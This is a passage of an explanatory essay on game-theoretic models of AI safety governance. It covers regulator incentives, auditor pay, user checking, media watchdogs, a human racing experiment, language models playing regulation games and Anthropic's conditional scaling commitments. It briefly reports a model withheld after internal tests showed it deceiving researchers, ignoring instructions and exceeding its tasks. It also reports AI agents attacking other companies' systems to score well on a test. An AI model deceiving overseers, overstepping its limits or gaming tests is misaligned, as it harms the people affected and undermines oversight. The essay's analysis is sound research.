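Somebody has to enforce the fines described so far, and enforcement costs money. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats regulators and users as players too. Like developers, regulators copy peers who do better, and so do users when they decide whether to adopt a product.

### Three populations

One user, one developer and one regulator are matched at random in each encounter. The user either adopts the product or doesn't, and the developer works safely or unsafely. The regulator is either lax or strict, and a strict one pays to detect and punish unsafe work. Regulators receive income only when users adopt the product, as if they were funded by a sales tax.

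| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| b_U | User's gain from a safe product | 4 |
| ε | Fraction of that gain that an unsafe product gives | Negative if it does harm |
| b_P | Developer's income from a user who adopts | 4 |
| c_P | Developer's cost of working safely | 0.5 |
| u | Fine that a strict regulator imposes on unsafe work | 1.5 |
| b_R | Regulator's income from a user who adopts | 4 |
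| c_R | Cost of being strict | 0.5 or 5 |
| v | Extra cost of punishing an unsafe developer | 0.5 |

Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers who are safe, and z the share of regulators who are strict. Each group's behaviour depends on one difference in payoff:

- A user gains b_U[y + ε(1 − y)] by adopting.
- A developer gains uxz − c_P by being safe.
- A regulator gains −c_R − vx(1 − y) by being strict.

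A strict regulator pays for enforcement but gets the same income as a lax one, so its gain from being strict is negative whatever the others do, and regulators all become lax. Lax regulators don't impose fines, so developers become unsafe however high the fine is set. Users still adopt if ε is positive, because an unsafe product is then better for them than none, but they stop adopting if ε is negative.

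### Why rewards for catching violations lead to cycles

Alalawi and colleagues next let the government pay regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. Suppose the reward is 2. If every user adopts and every developer is unsafe, a strict regulator receives 2 but loses 0.5 for being strict and 0.5 for punishing, a net gain of 1. If every developer is safe, a strict regulator catches nobody and loses 0.5.

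When ε is positive, developers and regulators cycle between strategies. Regulators gain from being strict when developers are unsafe, and strict regulators make developers safe. Once developers are safe, regulators no longer gain from being strict, so they become lax and unsafe work returns.

The share of safe developers ends each cycle where it began, so their average gain from being safe must be zero, and the average share of strict regulators is therefore c_P/u. By the same argument, the average share of unsafe developers is c_R divided by the reward minus v. Both averages are one third in the example. Doubling the fine would halve the average share of strict regulators but leave the average share of unsafe developers at one third, because a higher fine lets regulators relax sooner. Raising the reward from 2 to 3.5 would cut the average share of unsafe developers to one sixth.

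When ε is negative, users may leave during an unsafe phase. If ε is −0.2, users benefit from adopting only while more than a sixth of developers are safe. Once users have left, regulators have no income and no violations to catch, and the cycle can stop permanently.

### Users who can tell good regulators from bad

In a third version of the model, users can see whether a regulator is strict, and they choose between adopting only under a strict regulator and never adopting. A lax regulator now earns nothing, while a strict one earns b_R − c_R if all developers are safe and all users are discerning.

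Safe development, strict regulation and trust then form a stable state as long as the regulator's income exceeds the cost of being strict (b_R > c_R) and the fine exceeds the cost of safety (u > c_P). This holds even if regulators get no reward for catching unsafe developers. In Alalawi and colleagues' simulations, discerning users brought about this outcome when strictness cost 0.5, whether unsafe products were harmful or merely less useful.

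They could not do so when strictness cost 5, more than the regulator's income of 4. When even unsafe products benefited users, discerning users reduced adoption by refusing products that lax regulators had approved.

This result looks stronger than it is because the model assumes that users learn how strict a regulator is without losing any payoff, and that they cannot trust blindly. Suppose instead that users can trust blindly, and that getting the information slightly lowers discerning users' payoffs. When all developers are safe, users who trust blindly get a slightly higher payoff, so their numbers grow as they free ride on the vigilance of the others. With the example values, regulators still do better by being strict as long as at least 12.5% of users are discerning (c_R/b_R), but they become lax below that share.

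The model also needs several regulators who can learn from each other and whose income depends on their reputation. This describes competing audit firms fairly well, and perhaps national agencies that want companies to locate in their country. A single agency with a fixed budget wouldn't lose income by being lax.

### How distrust sustains itself

Lax regulation, unsafe development and user distrust can form a stable state if unsafe products harm users. Users are right to stay away, because the products would harm them. Developers gain nothing from making products safe, because nobody would buy them. Regulators have no income to protect, so they have no reason to become stricter.

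Discerning users don't remove this trap. When all developers are unsafe and regulators get no reward for catching them, a regulator gains from being strict only if more than about 14% of users (c_R/(b_R − v)) would respond to it. Even then, a developer gains from being safe only if the share of discerning users multiplied by the share of strict regulators (xz) is above one third. If half of users are discerning, more than two thirds of regulators must already be strict.

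Even if a government forced every regulator to be strict, developers would still be unsafe and users would still stay away. In this model, regulators fine developers only for unsafe products that people use. With no users, an unsafe developer pays no fine, while a safe one still pays for precautions. The government could change this by fining unsafe development whether or not anyone uses the product. Developers would then become safe before users returned, which would give users a reason to return.

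### Paying auditors for vigilance

Governments may leave inspection to private auditors. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a "regulatory market", in which the government sets targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private firm to show they meet them. *Both eyes open* adds an auditor to the early technology race to examine how the government should pay these firms.

An auditor can be vigilant, which costs it 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, or lax, which costs nothing and catches nobody. A caught company must slow to half the speed of safe work, so it may lose the prize. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company can now expect about 40 per round from the prize, compared with nothing when there is no auditor.

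Companies can see how vigilant their auditor is before they choose, so they can be safe only when somebody competent is watching. The paper compares a bounty for each catch with a regular payment that the government takes back if the auditor misses a violation. With either payment set at 1.2, auditors earn:

| Companies are | Bounty: vigilant | Bounty: lax | Regular pay: vigilant | Regular pay: lax |
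|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is vigilant | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because companies behave safely when the auditor is vigilant, which leaves the auditor with nobody to catch. A bounty above 1.67 would make vigilance worthwhile if companies were always unsafe, but no bounty is large enough when companies respond to the auditor.

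Regular pay rewards auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour. Companies behave well under a vigilant auditor, so it keeps its pay, but they behave unsafely under a lax one, so it loses its pay. For this to work, the payment must exceed the extra cost of vigilance divided by 1 − p², where p is the chance that a lax auditor catches an unsafe company. If p is zero, the payment only has to exceed that extra cost. If p is 0.5, it must exceed about 1.33 times the extra cost.

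This scheme also makes auditors vigilant mainly where vigilance changes what companies do. Where risks are so low that companies stay unsafe under any auditor, a vigilant auditor loses 0.57 and stops being vigilant. A payment above about 2.8 would keep it vigilant even there, and the paper finds that very generous payments cause over-regulation. A high detection rate can also cause over-regulation. At a payment of 1.2, a detection rate of about 60% struck the best balance.

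Vigilance still lapses at times. If companies become safe out of habit, a lax auditor earns 1.2 and a vigilant one 0.2, so auditors relax until unsafe work becomes profitable again. *Both eyes open* compares this complacency with that of the credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to find the violations the auditor missed. The calculations assume that the government always finds them. If it finds only one in four, the payment has to be four times as large. According to the paper, a regulatory market needs a capable government monitor behind it, so private auditors can extend public oversight but can't replace it.

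### Whether to trust or check

Users can also inspect products themselves. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model a user who deals with the same developer for ten rounds and can pay to check whether the product is safe. They define trust as checking less often. Users have five strategies:

- always adopt, without checking;
- never adopt;
- check every round, and stop adopting if the product was unsafe;
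- do the same, but check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row;
- check every round at first, but after three unsafe rounds in a row, stop adopting and check only a quarter of the time.

There is no separate population of regulators, and an unsafe developer pays a fixed fine in each round in which the user adopts. Three uniform outcomes can be stable:

| Outcome | Stable if |
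|---|---|
| Unsafe products that nobody adopts | Unsafe products harm users |
| Unsafe products that everybody adopts | Unsafe products benefit users, and the fine is below the cost of safety |
| Safe products that everybody adopts | The fine is above the cost of safety |

The cost of checking appears in none of these conditions, but it matters a lot when the fine is too small. In the main example, a user gains 4 per round from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer earns 4 from each adoption, safety costs it 0.5, and the fine is 0.1. If no users check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round and a safe one 3.5. But a user who checks stops adopting after the first unsafe round, so an unsafe developer averages 0.39 per round from that user. A developer therefore earns more by being safe once about 11% of users check, even if the rest adopt blindly.

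Those users need a reason to check. When every developer is safe, checking is a waste of money. Compared with adopting blindly, it pays only if enough developers are unsafe:

| Cost of checking once | Checking every round pays if the unsafe share exceeds | Checking less after three safe rounds pays if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 1 | Never | Never |

The simulations fit this pattern. When the cost of checking was low, all developers soon became safe despite the weak fine. At a cost of 0.5, behaviour cycled as users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users started checking again. At a cost of 1, users first adopted the product without checking, developers turned unsafe, and users then abandoned it.

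Bashir and colleagues also replaced imitation with trial-and-error learning. Safe behaviour persisted at higher checking costs when learners experimented more. With one choice in ten made at random, 56% of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2. Experimenting keeps a few users checking even when it isn't worth the cost, and those few are enough to make unsafe work less profitable.

Publishing test results and audits in a standard form would make it easier for users to check safety. This would help most where fines are weak. In this model, users don't need to check at all if a regulator can reliably impose a fine above the cost of safety.

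### Journalists as watchdogs

Most users can't inspect an AI system or its regulator, so they depend on what others report. In May 2024, a post went viral about Google's AI search feature suggesting adding glue to pizza sauce, and Google changed the feature without any regulator being involved.

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators, such as journalists, as a fourth population, and have also run the game with language models in the four roles. A commentator can investigate, at a cost c_I, and always report correctly. Or it can save the money and be wrong with probability p_w. When users follow its advice, a correct report improves its reputation by b_I and a wrong one damages it by c_w. If all users follow the reports, investigating pays when

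p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I

For instance, if careless reports are wrong half the time, a correct report is worth 5 and a wrong one costs 1, then investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than 3. That limit falls to 1 if only a third of users follow the reports. Careful journalism is therefore worthwhile only when enough users follow the reports, and in the state of general distrust none do.

The effect of the media depends on whom they investigate. When commentators investigate developers, safe development can be stable even with lax regulators. Users avoid any developer that gets a bad report, so safety pays without fines if the income from sales exceeds the cost of precautions. Strict regulators then disappear because there are no unsafe developers for them to fine.

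Commentators who investigate regulators supply the information that discerning users had at no cost in Alalawi and colleagues' model. The good state is stable if the same two conditions on the fine and the regulator's income hold and commentators gain on balance from investigating.

Users in this model either follow the reports or never adopt. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove the regulators and also let users adopt blindly, pay for a careful news source, or follow a free one that is right half the time. With these options, safe products and trusting users can no longer last together. Behaviour either cycles or settles into distrust and unsafe development, a state that is always stable.

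In one of their examples, the careful source is right 90% of the time and costs 0.05. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Paying for news is then worthwhile only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Users do better to adopt everything above that range and nothing below it. Safety is profitable for developers only when more than 62.5% of users follow the careful source. That threshold is far higher than the 11% in Bashir and colleagues' example, mainly because precautions here cost half of what a developer earns from a sale.

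The outcome depends on the starting point. Behaviour cycled when half of the developers were safe at first, but collapsed into distrust when 45% were. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran their equations from 1,172,286 starting points, with somewhat different costs, and 38.6% of the runs ended in collapse. In simulations of 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried something new, the population regularly escaped from distrust, so the collapse need not be permanent in a small market.

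News can also be too inaccurate to help. Safety raises a developer's sales to readers of the careful source only to the extent that the source's reports are accurate. If precautions cost half the income from a sale, the source must be right more than 75% of the time for safety to be more profitable, even if everyone follows it. The model includes only random errors, but real outlets can also be biased for or against a company, which may make their reports less useful.

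User vigilance also may not prevent harm to other people, even with better reporting, because users protect themselves. A well-informed user might adopt a product that harms only others. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues exclude harms to society such as copyright violations and biased decisions. Adoption can also entrench a bad standard. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) shows that a community can become locked into an AI that audits its own actions for harm, even when the audit measures the wrong harms.

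### Which results survive a change of model

These models have many free parameters. The one by Balabanova and colleagues has 13, and nobody has measured them in a real industry. A modeller who chose the values freely could produce trust, collapse or endless cycles.

The conditions for stability use far fewer numbers. When users are discerning, the stability of the good state in Alalawi and colleagues' model depends on two comparisons, not on the size of the users' gain. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people wrote them and reused the same payoffs. A result is more convincing if we can see why it must hold and which assumption would break it.

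Regulators who are rewarded only for catching violations lose their incentive to enforce once enforcement succeeds, however large the reward. This happens to Alalawi and colleagues' regulators and to the auditors in *Both eyes open*. To avoid it, someone must reward vigilance even when there are no violations, or regulators must value vigilance for its own sake. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* assumes the latter, since its government gains from regulating even when all content is true.

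The trap of distrust is almost as general. It appears in all of these models that include users, provided that users are worse off with an unsafe product than with no product. In the misinformation model, it also requires that the government lose more than it gains by regulating.

Whether safety lasts or comes and goes is much less certain. It depends on whether users can trust a product without checking it, and whether checking takes them any effort. Both are true of most real products, so cycles are more plausible than the permanently good state that some of the models allow. The misinformation model has no such cycles because it assumes that a company earns nothing when users adopt false content, and so can't profit from their trust. This assumption is implausible for a company that sells advertising.

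The misinformation paper also overstates its main conclusion, that neither regulation nor market incentives alone can work. Its conditions allow a stable state with true content, willing users and no regulation if income from sales and the fear of losing a reputation together outweigh the cost of accuracy. Its equations add up sales, reputation, rewards and fines, so enough of one can make up for the lack of another.

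The required size of the fine is the result that transfers least well to other settings. In several of these models, the fine only has to exceed the cost of precautions, but the developers in them don't compete for a prize. In the technology race, a fine that small would rarely deter a developer from skipping precautions when its rivals take them.

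## Evidence on how people and companies behave in races

The models so far assume the payoffs of a race and the rule by which developers copy one another. In an experiment published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han offered similar payoffs to real people. They paired strangers online, asked them to act as companies competing for "technological supremacy", and paid them according to the result.

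### A race between human players

In each round, both players chose between safe work, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe work, which moved them 1.5 steps. The payoffs in each round were the same as in Han and colleagues' example without detection, ranging from 0.6 for a safe player facing an unsafe rival to 2.4 for an unsafe player facing a safe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which gives nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

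The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. As in the original model, the chance of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe rounds. The maximum chance here was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players knew the maximum and could see their own risk on screen.

The main analysis covers 338 people. This table gives the average earnings that the rules imply for players who never change their behaviour, and the share of unsafe moves that participants made from the second round on:

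| Maximum risk | Two safe players earn | Two unsafe players earn | Unsafe player earns against a safe one | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected less unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play.

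Participants were unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the theory predicts less unsafe behaviour at 90%. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, safety becomes risk dominant when the maximum risk passes 66%. When selection is strong, Fernández Domingos and Han's own model has nearly all moves unsafe at 60% and nearly none at 90%. The sample is large enough that a true difference of even ten percentage points is unlikely. At 90%, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 14p each from the race, compared with £1.18 if both had been safe.

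Unsafe play was more common at a maximum risk of 10%, and the difference from each of the other groups is statistically significant in simple tests. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, partly because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% at a maximum risk of 60% and 43% at 90%. The tests also assume that the two members of a pair acted independently, but each was reacting to the other. In regressions that adjust for the pairing and for nationality, age, sex and risk attitudes, the differences between risk levels are no longer significant.

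### What predicted an unsafe move

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not registered in advance. The clearest was that players were more likely to be unsafe after their rival had been unsafe. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8. For a player who was safe in the last round and would otherwise have a 50% chance of being unsafe, a rival's unsafe move raises that chance to about 65%.

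The registered form of the analysis gives a weaker result. It allows each pair its own baseline, which accounts for some of the tendency of rivals to become alike. The coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), enough to raise a 50% chance of acting unsafely to 57%. Players in that analysis were also less likely to act unsafely if they had just done so while their rival acted safely, so some pairs may have been taking turns.

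The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). The effect isn't significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. In the same regression, players who had just been unsafe were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again when they were further ahead.

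The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the player's character in this game. Each extra unsafe move adds half a step, so a player can be ahead only by having made more unsafe moves than the rival. People who like unsafe moves will therefore tend to be ahead, which would hide some of any effect that fear of falling behind has on play. The same rule means that outright winners must have made more unsafe moves than losers.

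Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased unsafe play. Unsafe work earned more in each round whatever the rival did, and some people might have chosen it for that reason alone. A group playing without a rival would have helped separate the two motives. In addition, the setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk.

### Opening unsafe and then copying

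Many participants opened with an unsafe move and then responded to what their rival did. To represent them, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy to the safe, unsafe and conditionally safe ones. A player using it is unsafe in the first round, then copies the rival's last move. They call it "Conditionally Antisocial Safe", shortened here to "unsafe-first".

Against a player who is always safe, an unsafe-first player makes one unsafe move and wins by half a step. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries a 10% chance of a setback. The unsafe-first player can expect to earn 99, while two players who are always safe would earn 59 each. Unconditional safety is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

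Two unsafe-first players never become safe, because each keeps copying the other's unsafe moves. An unsafe-first player and a conditionally safe one take turns playing unsafe, because each copies the other's previous move. They tie if the race has an even number of rounds, and the unsafe-first player wins if the number is odd.

With strong selection (β = 2), always being unsafe does best up to a maximum risk of about 20%, the unsafe-first strategy from there to about 60%, and conditional safety above that. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player does better by losing to an unsafe rival than by matching it, because only a winner can suffer a setback. A conditionally safe player who falls half a step behind an unsafe rival is certain to keep about 17, while an unsafe player facing the same rival has an expected payoff of only 6.8.

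### How closely the evolutionary model fits

The participants' behaviour did not change abruptly at those boundaries, as it would under strong selection. Fernández Domingos and Han got the best match by setting the mutation rate at 5% and the intensity of selection at only 0.01, where payoffs barely influence copying. When the maximum risk is 90%, for example, a player in an unsafe pair earns 6.8 and a player in a safe pair earns 59. The chance that the poorer player copies the richer one is 63%, compared with 50% if payoffs had no influence.

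When selection is weak, the boundary where two strategies do equally well stays in the same place, but crossing it changes behaviour much less, because the population is a mixture of strategies on both sides and the mixture changes gradually. If all four strategies were equally common, half of all moves would be unsafe, which is close to what participants did. A regulator who saw that 56% of an industry's work was unsafe could not tell from that figure which side of a boundary the industry was on.

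The boundary blurs because weak selection is combined with frequent experiments. Weak selection alone would not blur it. With 100 players, only the safe and unsafe strategies, and very rare mutations, β = 0.01 would still make the population almost always unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% and almost always safe at 90%. The sharp zones in Han and colleagues' map therefore depend on new strategies being rare, and nobody has shown that they are rare among companies.

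The fit also doesn't test imitation. Each participant played one race and saw only one rival, so nobody could find out which strategies earned the most elsewhere and copy them. The fitted β describes how noisy people's choices were in three groups. To test the copying rule, an experiment would have to let people play several races and show them how others had done.

### Language models as players

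In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in place of people. Three copies of the same language model played the user, the developer and the regulator in a game taken from Alalawi and colleagues' model. Some games used OpenAI's GPT-4o and others used Mistral Large. The players couldn't communicate, and they played either one round or ten.

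The instructions put Alalawi and colleagues' payoffs into words. The regulator earned 4 from each adoption, and being strict cost it either 0.5 or 5. An unsafe product gave the user either a fifth of the benefit of a safe one or a small loss. Buscemi and colleagues also varied the regulator's reward for catching unsafe work. Half of the settings used what they call conditional trust, where a user who chose to trust adopted the product only if the regulator was strict.

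In single rounds, conditional trust made GPT-4o players more trusting and more compliant, but shifted Mistral Large players towards distrust, unsafe development and lax regulation. GPT-4o players also tended to cooperate when strict regulation cost 5, although a strict regulator of a safe developer then loses 1 and a lax one loses nothing. The GPT-4o players therefore weren't simply following the payoffs.

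When GPT-4o played the roles of developers and regulators, they started out cooperative but became less so over ten rounds. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered. When Buscemi and colleagues told one player to be, for example, cautious or aggressive, the two models behaved more alike, and the usual result was distrust and unsafe development.

These results can't replace evidence about firms. The game has only one developer, so there is no race. No player goes bankrupt or copies a richer one, and replacing one language model with another can reverse the result. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models combine the stated payoffs with what they learned from text about real regulators and companies. Pham and colleagues had language models play the race itself, in a paper titled *Humans Are More Diverse*. Diversity matters in this race because one unsafe developer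 can take the prize from all the others.

Such games are better evidence about AI agents that might one day make these decisions for a company or a regulator. Researchers would still have to test the particular system being used, since GPT-4o and Mistral Large are long out of date.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Companies' payoffs aren't public, but some companies publish policies saying when they will hold back. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a voluntary policy like this since 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise didn't depend on what other developers did.

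Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, changed this. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry and will not promise to adopt alone. An appendix lists three commitments that depend on rivals:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
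| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have, or will soon have, such a model can make strong arguments of this kind | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
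| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means able to double the pace of AI progress. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Unlike the strategies in Han and colleagues' model, the commitment to delay while in the lead depends on Anthropic's position in the race. The commitment to match careful competitors works more like the unsafe-first strategy than like conditional safety, because it requires nothing until the others have shown that they are careful. If every company made only that promise, they could all keep it without slowing down. Anthropic's policy includes other commitments, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free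 to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. This argument concerns total risk, whereas developers in the evolutionary models respond only to their own earnings. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", which could reflect concern about either risk or earnings.

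In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers regard the change as a broken commitment. Still, changing a promise is not an observed unsafe move, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

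Some of Anthropic's commitments don't depend on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But limits on the pace of development would need coordination across the industry. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

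Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the evidence doesn't establish which game it is. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development. Their support suggests that they would prefer everyone being able to slow down to nobody being able to, and players have that preference in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. To tell the games apart, we'd need to know whether a company would still race if it were sure the others would not.

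Companies may also copy safe behaviour. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first safety policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this can happen. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. If so, safe behaviour helps a company recruit, which the race model leaves out. However, Amodei is a chief executive defending his company's strategy, and outside pressure could have led several companies to adopt similar policies.

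### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the reason was that the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October, and its main improvement was in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

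OpenAI may have given up little by this apparent choice of safety in the middle of a race. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two related models only a week before. A model that ignores instructions is also a worse product, especially if it is marketed as able to work unsupervised. Concern for the public, fear of a failed launch and worry about reputation would each have led to the same decision. Fortune had reported weeks earlier that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

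Anthropic's motives are just as hard to judge. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that the company called for the option of a pause days after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that circumstances sometimes force it to act in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

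We could infer little about speed and risk even from a purely selfish decision. In an early race between two developers, safe behaviour can give a company a higher payoff than unsafe behaviour only if q is below 1/2, however much the company trusts its rival. So if OpenAI had cared only about its own payoff in such a race, shelving the model would imply only that it believed q was below 1/2, which could mean a speed of 1.2 with a setback probability above 58%, or a speed of 3 with one above 83%. If OpenAI also cared about its reputation or about harm to others, q could be higher than 1/2.

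### Why speed and risk are hard to measure

The experimenters told players exactly how much faster unsafe work was and how likely a setback was. Companies have to guess both, and outsiders have even less information to go on.

To measure the speed advantage s, we would have to compare the same project with and without precautions, but a company carries out each project only once. We can estimate s roughly from project schedules. If safety tests and repairs take six weeks of a 26-week project, dropping them would shorten it to 20 weeks, so s would be 26/20, or 1.3. The true figure could be higher if the safety staff moved to other work on the project, or lower if the untested model needed more repairs later.

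Precautions also differ too much for a single value of s to describe them all. Anthropic says it introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost, which suggests that s is close to 1 for those. For protection against theft by the most capable states, it cites a report that calls the necessary security "currently not possible". A company that waited for that security before continuing might never finish, so s would have no upper limit.

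The setback probability p_r is even harder to estimate, because it is the chance of total loss. If 20 unsafe projects had all avoided total loss, a p_r as high as 14% would still be consistent with that record at the 95% confidence level. This limit also assumes that the next project is no riskier than the last 20, which is doubtful when each new system is more capable than the one before.

Real accidents rarely match the model's definition of a setback. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score well on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI lost some time, which matters but is far from the total loss that counts as a setback in the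 model.

Even fairly narrow ranges for s and p_r would leave the main question open. If s is between 1.2 and 2 and p_r is between 0.3 and 0.7, q could be anything from 0.36 to 1.4. At the lower end, two safe developers would earn almost three times as much as two unsafe ones, and at the upper end the unsafe ones would earn 40% more.

Better records would improve estimates of speed (s) more than estimates of risk (p_r). The outside evaluators that Amodei proposes would check companies' safety practices and report incidents. They could also record how long each precaution delays a project, and data from several companies would narrow the range for s. Counting near misses would improve estimates of p_r less, because nobody yet knows how many near misses there are for each disaster.

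## Natural selection as a guide to technology policy

If nobody can measure how much time precautions take or how often skipping them ends in ruin, a government could let competition determine which precautions companies adopt. Companies would try different practices, and the profitable ones would spread. The practices that became common would then have passed a test that no official could have run in advance.

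### The case for deferring to selection

Three economists supplied the ideas behind this argument, although they were writing about markets in general. Alchian showed that competition can select workable practices that nobody understands. Plants grow more on the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, which requires no knowledge of light. Companies can likewise copy a lucky rival's practice without knowing why it works.

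In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that businesses which happen to act like well-informed profit maximisers gain resources and expand, while the rest shrink (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*). He concluded that economists could assume that firms maximise profit, however those firms make their decisions. This was a stronger claim than Alchian's, which was only that the survivors are better than their actual competitors.

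In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) explains why an official can't do the same job. We hold races and examinations because we don't know beforehand who will do best. Markets also reveal hidden facts, such as what customers want and who can supply it most cheaply. Much of this knowledge is a knack for spotting opportunities, which people couldn't report to a government agency. Hayek concedes that nobody can check how well competition works in the cases that matter, because they would already need to know the facts. His evidence is that societies that rely on competition have discovered more than others. He also insists on judging markets against other available methods, not against an ideal.

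Applied to safety, the argument is that an industry can learn by trial and error what no regulator knows. If an engineer suspects that a slow test is useless, the company can drop it. If the engineer is right, the company gets ahead and its competitors drop the test too. If not, the company suffers and they keep it. The outcome only has to be better than what a less informed regulator would have chosen.

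This works only if several things are true:

- A company's profit reflects the harm that its practices do.
- Companies try each practice many times.
- Other companies can see the failures and survive them.
- Selection works faster than conditions change.
- If more than one practice could last, the better one wins.

### Profit and harm

Lawsuits, insurance premiums and angry customers often turn harm to outsiders into a loss for the company that caused it, as defenders of markets say, but only up to the value of the company. If a company is worth €1 billion and an accident would do €10 billion of damage, the owners stand to lose only a tenth of that amount.

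Profit can also mislead when the harm falls on competitors. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that Friedman's claim can fail when firms have market power. A firm that gives up some profit may still outlast its rivals if it hurts them more than it hurts itself, which Schaffer calls "spiteful" behaviour. An example is the lone corner-cutter in a race between five firms with a setback probability of 0.9. It earns less than if it had stayed safe, but its rivals earn nothing, so others copy it. Selection therefore favours cutting corners, although this makes every firm poorer, including the one that started it.

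The unsafe winner of this race suffers a setback nine times out of ten, and then nobody gets the prize. The harm therefore differs from that of ordinary competition, in which a bad shop loses customers to a good one but the customers are better off.

### Enough trials

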